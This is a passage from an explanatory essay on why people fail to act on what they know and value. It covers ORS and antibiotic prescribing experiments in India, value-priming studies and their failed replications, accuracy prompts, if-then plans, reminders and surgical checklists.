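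Each provider got one visit from an actor posing as the parent of a two-year-old who was at home. Some actors asked for ORS, some asked for antibiotics, and some left the choice to the provider. A fourth group also left the choice to the provider but said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from recommending an expensive drug. The *Pre-analysis plan for “What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea”*, by Wagner, Zutshi and colleagues, assigned every actor to all four roles so that the actors' personalities could not explain differences between the roles. In half the towns, the researchers gave all the providers a six-week supply of ORS beforehand.

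| Change | Effect on the share of providers giving ORS | Share of under-prescribing that the barrier explains |
|---|---|---|
| Actor asks for ORS | Up 27 points, from 28% to 55% | 42% |
| Provider gets free ORS | Up 7 points | 6% |
| Actor will buy elsewhere | No effect on average, up 9 points at pharmacies | 5% |

Wagner and colleagues calculated the last column by combining the size of each barrier's effect with how common the barrier is. For example, a barrier that lowers prescribing by 20 points but affects only one clinic in ten lowers the average by 2 points. The three barriers together explain 53% of the under-prescribing, so nearly half has some other cause.

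Providers thought that only 18% of their patients wanted ORS. In a survey of more than 1,000 caregivers, 48% said it was the best treatment, according to the Indian news site South First, but only 16% had said so when they went for help. The providers' estimate was close to the share of parents who had told them this, but they wrongly assumed that parents who did not mention ORS did not want it.

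Zachary Wagner, who led the study, told Global Health NOW that providers often see ORS as a supplement and assume parents have come for something stronger. ORS prevents dehydration but does not stop the diarrhoea, so parents cannot see it working. In South First's *Why do Indian doctors keep prescribing antibiotics when they know they shouldn't?* (2025), one provider says that parents given only ORS would go to another doctor and might think the first one knew too little.

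That fear is partly about money. When an actor buys medicine elsewhere, the provider loses the profit on that sale but may still want the family to come back. The 5% in the table therefore covers only the profit from the sale, and even that result may not hold in other countries. The pre-analysis plan cites experiments by Currie and colleagues in China, where patients' preferences had little effect on antibiotic prescribing and providers overprescribed only when they stood to gain.

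Suppose giving the right treatment is worth 3 points to a provider, and losing a family as customers subtracts 10. He will give ORS alone only if he puts the chance of losing them below 30%. If he thinks most parents want something stronger, he will give an antibiotic. If he then learns that they would be happy with ORS, he will switch to it, even though his medical knowledge and values haven't changed.

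This provider has not forgotten about ORS. If he believes that a child's health should come before his income, he has a weighting failure, because he gives his income more weight than he thinks it should have. If he really does value his income more, he is acting on his own values, and his only mistake is about what parents want.

### Could the request have been a reminder?

An actor playing a parent who asks for ORS shows the provider what the parent wants, but also mentions ORS, which some providers may not have thought of until then. Gick and Holyoak's students likewise did not think of the story about the general until they got a hint.

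There is some evidence against this. Providers who can explain why they avoid ORS have clearly thought about it, although we can't tell from a few interviews how many providers are like them. The free ORS packets in clinics should also have reminded providers of it, but they raised prescribing by only 7 percentage points. Even that increase may have come from providers having ORS to sell, not from the reminder.

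A provider who wants to please parents with an antibiotic could still add ORS for a few cents. Most practitioners in Bihar said in the vignette that they would give both, but only about 17% gave both to the actor. Wagner suggests that providers prescribe one medicine instead of several because parents suspect them of selling unnecessary medicines. But the practitioners in Bihar gave an average of 1.8 medicines for diarrhoea, which means many were willing to prescribe more than one. Some may have thought of antibiotics first and never considered ORS.

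Actors could test this by mentioning ORS without asking for it. They could say that a neighbour's child took it last year, but that they would be happy with any treatment. If this raised prescribing as much as a request did, forgetting would be the better explanation. The answer matters because a checklist might help a provider who forgets ORS but would do little for one who is afraid of losing the family as customers.

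### Providers who knew that antibiotics were wrong

*Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the antibiotics that providers gave in the same experiment, so it is not a replication. When given a vignette about a child with viral diarrhoea, half of the providers said they would give antibiotics. The other half correctly said they would not, but 62% of them gave antibiotics to the actor anyway. Overall, 70% of providers gave the actor antibiotics.

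Wagner and colleagues estimate that antibiotic prescribing would fall by 30 percentage points if every provider who knew better acted on that knowledge, but by only 6 points if every provider had perfect knowledge. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Half of the providers knew better, and 62% of that half still prescribed antibiotics, so the overall rate would fall by 31 points if they stopped. Since the overall rate was 70%, about 78% of the other half must have prescribed antibiotics too. If they learned the guideline and then behaved like their better-informed colleagues, their rate would drop from 78% to 62%, which would lower the overall rate by only 8 points.

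When actors asked for oral rehydration salts (ORS), antibiotic prescribing fell by 17 percentage points, according to Duke University. Neither free ORS nor a promise to buy elsewhere made a meaningful difference.

The researchers also asked 1,189 caregivers to choose between imaginary providers, and the caregivers did not prefer those who gave antibiotics. Wagner and colleagues conclude that providers are wrong about what parents want. But parents, like providers, can say one thing in a hypothetical case and do another in practice. A provider who has watched families leave for a rival may know something about parents that a survey does not reveal. A better test would follow families after a visit to see whether those who got only ORS were less likely to return.

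### Does answering a case show knowledge?

Providers may treat a vignette as an exam and give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Researchers have tried to prevent this. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, for example, interviewers asked providers to proceed as they would with a real patient, but the providers still knew it was a test.

CIDRAP's *Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing* reports that providers who had answered correctly were only 5% less likely to prescribe antibiotics when actors expressed no preference, but 20% less likely when actors asked for ORS. Knowledge therefore made more difference when providers had no reason to think that the parent wanted something stronger. This is what one would expect if providers knew the right treatment and set it aside to please parents, whereas answers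 given only for show should have little to do with how they treat patients.

The results from Bihar are less clear. Practitioners who knew more about diarrhoea asked the actor more of the right questions but were no less likely to give harmful drugs.

The objection is partly right, since someone can know a guideline without agreeing with it. In an interview in New Delhi more than 15 years ago, a provider said, "Of course, the WHO and others keep saying that we should only give ORS." Someone who thought the rule was wrong could say this, but this provider's stated worry was that the mother would go to another doctor, not that ORS would fail. Researchers could learn more about what providers believe by asking which treatment they would give their own child.

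Providers might also be more careful with a real child in the room. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using records of 2,212 real visits observed in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria between 2013 and 2015. In vignettes, 77% of providers recommended fluids for dehydration, but only 51% of the children with that diagnosis got them. For malaria, 87% of providers recommended the right type of drug and 76% of children got it. For pneumonia, the figures were almost equal (75% and 74%), which would make sense if providers hand out antibiotics readily.

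Only 108 children were diagnosed with dehydration, so the estimate of the first gap is imprecise. Providers knew someone was watching and may have tried harder than usual, in which case the everyday gap is larger. Lack of knowledge explained between 0% and 40% of the cases in which children did not get the right treatment, depending on the country and illness.

How much knowledge a vignette reveals also depends on the cues it contains. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, interviewers read out a list of treatments and providers said which they would give; 95% chose fluids for dehydration. In Nigeria, providers had to name the treatments themselves, and only 64% mentioned fluids. Different training may explain part of the gap, but recognising a treatment on a list is also easier than recalling it. A provider who recognises oral rehydration solution on a list may not think of it during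 a consultation, so a vignette with prompts can make a failure to recall a treatment look like a decision not to use it.

### Newer trials

The Indian experiment showed what happens when a parent asks for ORS, but few parents do. Wagner and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether providers would prescribe differently if told how many parents want ORS. Wagner has also planned a trial that gives ORS directly to households, which could save lives without changing what providers do.

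*The Role of Retail Providers in Antimicrobial Resistance* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes an experiment that sends actors to 200 retail providers in Kenya and varies which drugs they request and how much they seem to care about price. The results could help explain why patients' wishes mattered so much in India and so little in China. *Effects of a comprehensive antibiotic stewardship program on antibiotic prescribing* (Wei, Zhuo and Hicks, 2026) reports a trial in 34 township hospitals in rural China. The programme combined training and guidelines with other measures, so a change in prescribing could not show on its own whether the doctors had lacked knowledge or had not been using it.

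## Do people act on their values when reminded of them?

A reminder might help a provider in Bihar who prescribes a child the wrong drug because he isn't thinking of his values. It would help much less with one who cares less about the child's health than he says. Psychologists have tried to separate these cases by reminding people of honesty, equality or the environment and recording what they do.

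### When should a reminder work?

Most of this research tests the hypothesis that a stored value guides a choice only when it is active, meaning that it is in mind or close enough to affect the choice. The second part of the hypothesis is that activating a value changes the choices only of people who hold it. Elga and Rayo's access tables allow for this, since each row can have its own values.

A simple formula makes the predictions clearer. Let S be how strongly a person holds a value and A how active it is at the moment, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that the value's pull on the choice is

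pull = A × S

If a reminder raises A from 0.2 to 0.7, the pull on someone with S = 0.8 rises from 0.16 to 0.56, while the pull on someone with S = 0.1 rises from 0.02 to 0.07. A reminder also does little for people who already have the value in mind, however strongly they hold it, because A can't rise much further. Reminders should therefore work best on people who hold the value strongly but aren't thinking about it.

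### Green televisions and charities

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from six studies by Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision-Making*. Priming environmental values made people pay more attention to environmental information about products, give it more weight and make greener choices, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. One of the tasks was to choose a television, according to Hendriks (2020), in *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions*. In another study, Verplanken and Holland had people focus on themselves rather than on any value, and those with central altruistic values then donated in line with those values.

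These results fit the formula, but they depend on a prime affecting some kinds of people differently from others, and small studies often get such interactions wrong. *Subliminal Influence on Generosity* (Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues, 2016) later tested the same idea in Finland with real money. In the experiment, 307 people, mostly students, each made ten decisions about how to divide €20 between themselves and a charity, and the researchers carried out one of the ten. Before each decision, two words flashed on the screen for 17 thousandths of a second each. Some people got words connected with the welfare of all people and nature, which psychologists call *universalism*, and others got neutral words. Most participants had filled in a questionnaire about their values a week earlier, so the words could not have affected those answers.

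| Universalism score a week earlier | Average gift after neutral words | Average gift after universalism words |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | €10.38 | €11.62 |
| Below the median | €9.10 | €8.96 |

Across all participants, the flashed words made no significant difference to gifts. Among people with high scores, gifts rose by 12%. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076), but passed it once Andersson and colleagues adjusted for other things, such as how much people admired each charity. The hypothesis, however, is about the difference between the words' effect on high scorers and their effect on the other group. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a difference of about €1.40 with a standard error of about €1, so it could easily be chance. The effect also disappeared in many analyses that left out people who could read at least one of the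 flashed words. Leaving them out may be too strict, because people who had seen the universalism words were better at reading them afterwards, perhaps because of the priming.

Other studies have found little evidence that reminding people of their values changes what they do. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* found no strong or consistent effect of priming on values or behaviour, although people's values did correlate with their choices. Hendriks asked some people to rate pictures of landscapes before they answered questions about recycling, and others to rate them afterwards. Rating the pictures first made no difference to the answers of the 108 participants analysed. But everyone had read at the start that the study was about the environment and recycling, so the comparison group may have had the same values in mind. Attitudes to recycling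 also averaged 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

Some primes have had unexpected effects. In *Hear what I appreciate*, Sihvonen and Luomala (2017) showed Finnish shoppers one of three short videos or no video. The videos were meant to prime health (with the slogan "Feel good!"), responsibility ("Choose wisely!") and status ("Make an impression!"). The shoppers then chose groceries in a survey, where seven of the products came in healthy, responsible and prestigious versions. People who saw no video picked the healthy version 1.06 times on average. All three videos raised this by a similar amount, to between 1.37 and 1.48, so watching a video may have mattered more than which value it primed. The responsibility video also lowered the average number of responsible choices, from 2.32 to 2.00.

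Reminding people of one value can also make them act less on a competing one. In an experiment in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009), 107 psychology students each sorted words about achievement (such as "ambitious"), words about kindness (such as "helpful") or the names of foods. They then did a word puzzle, and the researcher asked whether they would take part in more research without pay. Compared with the food group, the achievement group found more words in the puzzle but volunteered less time, while the kindness group volunteered more. If this is right, a hospital that reminds its staff of excellence might make them less helpful. But the increases in puzzle scores and volunteering were both larger than one standard deviation, about three times the average effect in the published priming literature, so a close replication would probably find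 much smaller effects.

### Values without reasons

*Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) offers a different explanation of why people fail to act on values they profess. A truism is a belief that almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people never need to work out why they hold it. If equality and helpfulness are truisms, people can rate them as very important and still have few arguments for them when acting on them becomes inconvenient.

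Maio and Olson tested whether people have good reasons for their values by asking them to analyse their reasons for particular ones. The exercise should not change the views of someone who already has good reasons, but people's ratings of their values changed. In a second experiment, the ratings changed only if the researchers had not given people supporting arguments. This evidence is indirect, because people explaining themselves may rely on the reasons that are easiest to put into words, even when they have better ones.

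If activation is all that matters, reminding people of a value should be enough to make them act on it. If people lack reasons, thinking of some should help more. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments that tested these predictions. People who had considered their reasons for a value acted on it more than people who had only been reminded of it. However, writing down reasons for helpfulness also keeps it in mind longer than rating it does, which could also explain the result. A fairer comparison group would spend just as long on the value without giving reasons, for example by describing helpful people they know.

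At least one attempt to extend the result to environmental behavior has failed. A student thesis from the University of Groningen, *The Motivating Effect of Reasons*, found that writing down reasons for environmental values did not make people act more sustainably than rating their feelings about those values. The experiment had 66 participants, so it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

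Having reasons for a value may do more to protect it than to activate it. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had come up with reasons to support equality were less persuaded by a later message against it. Reasons could also help protect a value against a person's own excuses, such as a shopper's thought that one flight or one steak makes no difference.

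A person can have a value in mind, and good reasons for it, without seeing that it applies. Frost (2006), in *The Use of Social Values*, concluded from four experiments that abstract values affect behaviour indirectly, through concrete examples of them in the situation. A manager who thinks of equality as a matter of equal pay may never connect it with whom he interrupts in meetings. This is an application failure, and a poster with the word "equality" on it would probably not help him. He needs an example that resembles his meetings, just as Gick and Holyoak's students did better on the tumour problem with a story that closely matched it.

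### The Ten Commandments and the signature

Honesty should be a good test of reminders, since nearly everyone values it and many people cheat a little. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Reminding them of moral standards should make this harder. In the first experiment, half the students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and half listed ten books they had read in high school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten and reported how many grids they had solved. Some had the chance to exaggerate, and among these students, those who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer grids on average than those who had listed books (d = 0.48).

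Researchers call this a moral reminder, but it is a prime, because nobody told the students to apply the Commandments to the test. The finding became one of the most cited about dishonesty. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues coordinated 25 close replications with 5,786 participants for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018). In the main analysis, which covered 19 of these replications and 4,674 people, those who recalled the Commandments reported solving 0.11 more grids than the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even the largest reduction in that range is about a sixteenth of the original effect.

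The University of Amsterdam's *Do moral reminders really reduce cheating* (2018) reports that the original researchers supplied their materials and answered questions about the procedure, so the method is unlikely to explain the result. The result also fits a wider pattern, since Mac Giolla and colleagues found that 94% of close replications of priming studies produced a smaller effect than the original.

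A related idea reached government forms and insurance policies. Lisa Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to remind people of honesty before they answered. The largest study used data from a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top appeared to report driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which suggested that they were less likely to understate their mileage to get a lower premium.

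In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they had not found the effect of signing first in five variations on the experiment, with 4,559 participants, or in a close replication with 1,235. The following year the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper, and in 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments too. The evidence against signing first comes from the 2020 experiments, since the retraction only removed evidence for it.

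These failures do not show that people ignore honesty when they think of it. People who add two grids to their score for money probably know that they are lying, so the value may already be active. In that case, the formula predicts that a reminder will have very little effect.

### Asking whether the news is true

People who share news online are more likely to be thinking about something else, such as whether a headline will amuse their friends, than about whether it is accurate. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, began with a survey in which one group judged whether headlines were accurate and another said which ones they would share. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only 6 points more willing to share true headlines than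 false ones. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news.

To test whether people were forgetting to consider accuracy, the researchers first asked some of them to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. These people were then less willing to share false headlines. In an experiment with more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links from two unreliable right-wing sites, the researchers sent users a similar question. Those users then shared news from slightly better sources, which makes it less likely that people were only trying to please an experimenter.

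Another of their experiments tried to separate the reasons for sharing falsehoods. Some participants had to judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it, and they shared about half as many false headlines as the others did. Of the false headlines that people would otherwise have shared, the researchers attributed

- 51% to inattention, because people stopped sharing them once they had considered accuracy;
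- 33% to confusion, because people shared them and believed they were true;
- 16% to preference, because people shared them while saying they were false.

About half of the sharing of false headlines came from people who weren't thinking about accuracy, a third from people who didn't know the headlines were false, and the rest from people who cared more about something else. The share for inattention is probably too high, because some people may have held back to avoid the embarrassment of calling a headline false and then saying they would share it.

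The effect of a single prompt is small, but it has replicated better than the effect of being reminded of the Ten Commandments. Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden (2021) repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's group on headlines about COVID-19. They found no significant effect with their first 701 participants. After they raised the total to 1,583, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it, a difference that was just significant. Pennycook and David Rand (2022) then combined all 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10%, which is equivalent to a drop from 40 false headlines in 100 to 36.

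Critics led by Steve Rathje argued in 2022 that accuracy prompts have little or no effect on American conservatives, who share more of the misinformation in these studies. Pennycook and Rand found no reliable difference by political ideology in their combined data. The prompts also did not reliably work better on people who said they valued accuracy more, although the activation hypothesis suggests they should. Perhaps too few people admit to not caring about accuracy for the difference to show. Until someone finds that difference, the studies are better evidence that attention matters than that prompts bring out a value people already hold.

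### Does studying ethics help?

If people fail to act well because they rarely think about morality, ethics professors should behave better than most. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, the researchers could also check what people did. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight.

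The gap between views and behavior was most striking for eating meat. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. But 37% of ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, about the same as the 38% across all three groups.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most matters, but this time they disapproved more of eating meat and also reported eating less of it. Ethicists can evidently act on their views about meat, so the American result may depend partly on what American ethicists' colleagues and families eat.

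An ethicist who has taught the arguments against eating meat for years can probably recall them, though they may not come to mind over dinner. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, not to be good by an absolute standard. On this view, an ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong, and sees decent colleagues eating it, decides that everyone is a little worse than previously thought and keeps eating it. The ethicist would then sincerely hold the value and have it in mind when choosing, but hold it less strongly than the survey answer suggests.

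Surveys of professors cannot show what studying ethics does, because people who choose to become ethicists may differ from others to begin with. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) therefore ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others read one on charitable giving. Both groups then discussed their topic for 50 minutes, after an optional related video. The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

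| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases with meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

These figures cover purchases of at least $4.99. A drop of 7 points after a single class is impressive, and it was measured from receipts rather than from students' reports of what they ate. In a later study by the same researchers, the share of purchases with meat fell from 30% to 23% after a similar class but stayed constant among 226 students who did not have that class.

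The class probably did more than remind students of a value they already held. A reminder alone should have changed their purchases but not their opinions, yet 14 percentage points more of them thought that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. Some may have heard a new argument, or realized for the first time that their concern for animals applied to what they ate. The researchers say it remains unclear which part of the teaching changed what students bought.

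### Lack of access or weak commitment?

Suppose Anna and Ben each order a burger, but would have ordered the vegetarian dish if the pull of their concern for animals had been above 0.5. Anna holds this value fully (S = 1), but it is barely active while she reads the menu (A = 0.2). Ben has it fully in mind (A = 1), but it matters little to him (S = 0.2). The pull is 0.2 for both, so they both order the burger, and would do so every time under the same conditions.

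A reminder that makes the value fully active distinguishes Anna from Ben. Anna's pull rises to 1 and she changes her order, while Ben's stays at 0.2. So if a person changes course after a reminder that adds no new reason, and is glad of it afterwards, the failure was probably one of access. Weak commitment is more likely if the person has the value clearly in mind, sees that it applies, and still gives it up for something minor.

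In practice, a reminder may change more than access. If a friend at the table says "I thought you cared about animals", Ben may order the vegetarian dish to avoid looking like a hypocrite. It would be better to remind him in private and see what he orders when nobody is watching. Someone who orders the burger despite the reminder may still care about animals. A person with S = 0.4 would order the burger, but might choose the vegetarian dish if it were cheaper or tasted better. Another person may judge that concern for animals should decide the matter, think of them clearly, and still order the burger because of its smell. That is a weighting failure, but to an observer it looks the same as Ben's order without a reminder.

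## What makes knowledge come into use when it is needed?

A reminder would have changed Anna's order, but only if it had reached her while she was reading the menu. She might hope to manage without one by learning how often people lose sight of their values in restaurants. Santos and Gendler (2014), in *Knowing is Half the Battle*, call this kind of hope the *G.I. Joe fallacy*. The name comes from a 1980s cartoon that ended with a moral lesson and the line "And knowing is half the battle," which they think greatly overstates the value of knowing.

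Santos and Gendler give the example of a $19.99 price. Most people know that this is practically $20, but it feels like a much better deal, even after they learn that the first digit misleads them. Santos and Gendler add that knowing about the G.I. Joe fallacy, the mistaken belief that being aware of a bias is enough to overcome it, does not protect anyone from it either.

Not all their examples are sound. They say that a prisoner seems a better candidate for parole to someone who has just had lunch, and connect this with the resource model of self-control. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same test of that model on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. The price example is better, but it only shows that a feeling can persist even when a person knows better. A shopper who still has the feeling can round the price up before deciding.

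In a 2021 working paper, Ariella Kristal and Santos divided the cases into two kinds. Some biases are like visual illusions, which look the same no matter how much you know about them. With others, knowledge would help, but people aren't attending to it when they need it. Anna's burger and the walnut cake are cases of the second kind, so a well-timed cue could help.

Teaching people about a bias has had mixed results. In one study, training designed to stop people from mistaking a growing sample for a growing proportion improved their judgements but did not remove the error. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge reported better results with a game that gave business students practice and feedback on their biases. Students who played it before working on a business case were 29% less likely than those who played it afterwards to choose an inferior solution that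 suited their first hypothesis.

### Comparing examples

In 1983, Gick and Holyoak looked for a way to help people connect the general's story with the tumour without a hint. It helped to give people two stories with the same solution and ask how the stories were alike. The second might be about firefighters who put out a burning oil well with many small hoses. When people had only one story, summarising it, seeing a diagram or even being told the principle behind it did not help.

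Someone who has read only the story about the general may store it as one about armies and roads. The oil well story has neither, so a person who compares the two is left with several weak forces that meet at one point. That description also fits the rays in the tumour problem. People who described the shared principle well were the most likely to solve that problem without a hint.

Comparing cases therefore helps people apply what they know, and it can work outside puzzles. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) gave management students two cases in which negotiators settled a disagreement about the future with a bet. Some students compared the cases, and others analysed them one at a time. In a later negotiation, those who had compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the same strategy. Both groups had read the same material, so the difference must have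 come from how they studied it.

A 2013 review of 57 experiments by Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn found that comparing cases improved results by about half a standard deviation on average. Most of these experiments measured learning, and people taking a test are already looking for something to apply. If the host had compared a pesto containing pine nuts with a curry containing ground almonds, she might have learned to ask what is in any dish she didn't cook, but she would still have had to think of asking.

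Comparing cases can also help people recall knowledge they had before any training. In 2009, Gentner and colleagues found that people who compared two negotiation cases were better at recalling a matching example from their own past. The researchers called this "reviving inert knowledge".

### If-then plans

Implementation intentions, the plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", connect an action to a cue in advance. They differ from an ordinary goal, such as "I want to eat better", which does not specify when to act. Gollwitzer and Sheeran, in *Implementation Intentions*, cite a review in which people carried out their good intentions about health only 53% of the time. The problems they describe match the four ways to buy the wrong cake quite well, and a host could make a plan for each:

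| What goes wrong | Kind of failure | A plan that might help |
|---|---|---|
| She forgets the allergy | Retrieval | If I walk into a food shop, I will ask myself who is coming |
| She does not think of nuts in a carrot cake | Application | If I like a cake, I will ask what is in it |
| She has second thoughts because the cake is beautiful | Weighting | If a cake with nuts tempts me, I will picture my friend in hospital |
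| She asks for "the usual" out of habit | Execution | If the baker asks what I want, I will say "a lemon tart" |

Forgetting seems to be common. Among women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so, 70% said they forgot, though some may have said this because it was a convenient excuse.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran think the plans work in two ways. Choosing a cue makes it easier to notice later, and linking it to an action lets the person act without deliberating again. In one experiment, people who planned when and where they would collect a coupon were quicker to recognise words connected with the place, such as "corridor", than people who had only set themselves the goal. They were also more likely to collect the coupon. Other experiments suggest that planners act faster and can carry out the plan while busy with something else.

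A plan does not give someone the motive to carry it out. Ben cares little about animals, so he would gain nothing from deciding to look at the vegetarian dishes first, and would probably drop the plan.

### How well do the plans work?

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that plans had an average effect of d = 0.65, which is large for something that takes a few minutes. A 2024 review of 642 tests by Sheeran and colleagues found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an if-then format, when people were highly motivated, and when people had rehearsed them.

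If-then plans probably have smaller effects in everyday life. The 2024 review's figure for strict if-then plans (0.43) relies heavily on laboratory studies in which researchers supplied the plan, as Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) point out in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*. They combined 12 comparisons, with 2,399 adults, in which people made such plans to eat more fruit and vegetables, and found an effect of 0.20, or about two extra portions a week. All the studies relied on what people said they had eaten.

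Self-reports can overstate how well planning works. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review in which planning had effects of 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported health behaviour, but only 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured behaviour.

Selective publication may also inflate the estimates. Melum and Martiny-Huenger found no clear sign of it in their 12 comparisons, but they cite an earlier estimate for healthy eating that fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after correction. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 52 effects for an average of 0.31. One correction lowered this to 0.15, while others left it between 0.35 and 0.39. Some of the methods behind the higher figures are unreliable when studies differ as much as these did. Leaving out the outliers gave 0.18. However, 36 of the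 52 effects were not statistically significant, so researchers had evidently published many disappointing results. The plans probably help, but their effect is perhaps a third of what the 2006 figure suggests.

Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2017) recommend planning prompts, which ask people when and where they will do something, as an inexpensive way to help them remember to do it at the right moment. In a 2011 trial by Milkman and others, prompting employees to write down a date and time raised the share who got a flu vaccine from 33% to 37%. The effect appeared only at sites that offered the vaccine on a single day, where anyone who forgot had no second chance.

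Repeated actions seem harder to change. Researchers asked 438 members of an American gym to choose the days and times of their workouts for the next two weeks, and asked 439 others to recall their past workouts. The planners made 2.3 visits on average, and those who recalled past workouts made 2.6. The planners were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had chosen as on another day, so they took the task seriously, but they may have written down when they would have come anyway.

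Melum and Martiny-Huenger would not count these calendar plans as if-then plans, because a person does not see or hear a time on a calendar. The distinction is reasonable, since a person can fail to notice six o'clock but not a shop door. But one of Gollwitzer and Sheeran's own model plans begins "if it is 5pm on Monday". The theory becomes harder to test if researchers exclude calendar plans only after those plans fail.

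The rationality community, people who try to improve their own reasoning and often write on LessWrong, calls its version *trigger-action plans*. It advises choosing a specific trigger and a small first action, so "when I put my bag down, I will take out the letter" is better than "I will deal with my post". In *Spaced repetition may be a helpful tool to develop or change habits*, Matuschak suggests rehearsing these plans on flashcards that come back at intervals. He gives no evidence that this works, but it fits the 2024 finding about rehearsal.

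### Reminders

A reminder comes from outside, so it doesn't depend on the person noticing a cue, as a plan does. Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to the Top of Mind*, tested reminders with people who had just opened savings accounts at three banks, in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines. The banks sent some customers a monthly text message or letter and others nothing.

Karlan and colleagues assume that people always attend to everyday spending but sometimes overlook large occasional expenses. Suppose a family needs $90 for school fees in three months. Each month there is a probability θ that they think of the fees before they spend their income. When they do, they save an equal share of what is still missing, which is a third in the first month, half in the second and all of it in the third. On average, they will be short by

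90 × (1 − θ/3) × (1 − θ/2) × (1 − θ)

If a reminder raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9, the average shortfall drops from about $28 to about $3.50, even though the family is no more patient and values school no more than before.

The actual effects were much smaller. Reminders raised the likelihood of reaching a savings goal by 3% and the amount people saved at the bank by 6%. Either the messages did little to increase attention, or most of the shortfall had other causes, such as people having no money to spare. Messages that mentioned what a customer was saving for worked twice as well as those that did not, which supports the idea that people had lost sight of the goal. These customers had all chosen to open a savings account, so the results may not apply to people who do not want to save.

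The evidence from single countries is weaker. *Text Message Reminders and Incentives to Save in Bolivia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials on poverty, reports that the rise in balances in Bolivia alone was not statistically significant. In another trial J-PAL describes, text messages did not lead people to open more accounts, and people who got messages made fewer transactions than those who did not. They did not necessarily save less, because transactions include withdrawals.

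Reminders about honesty or accuracy have had equally uneven results, and no message will remove a doctor's fear of losing customers.

### Checklists

A checklist is a set of reminders that people go through at a fixed point in a task. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, one of which is whether the patient has a known allergy. Surgical teams know that allergies matter, so the list is meant to stop them from forgetting to ask.

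Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
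| Eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. With over 200,000 operations, the study could have detected a fall in deaths as large as the one reported in 2009. Neither study had a comparison group, so other improvements could explain the earlier result. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent, and they may not have used the list properly. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but a team can tick the allergy item without asking anyone about allergies.

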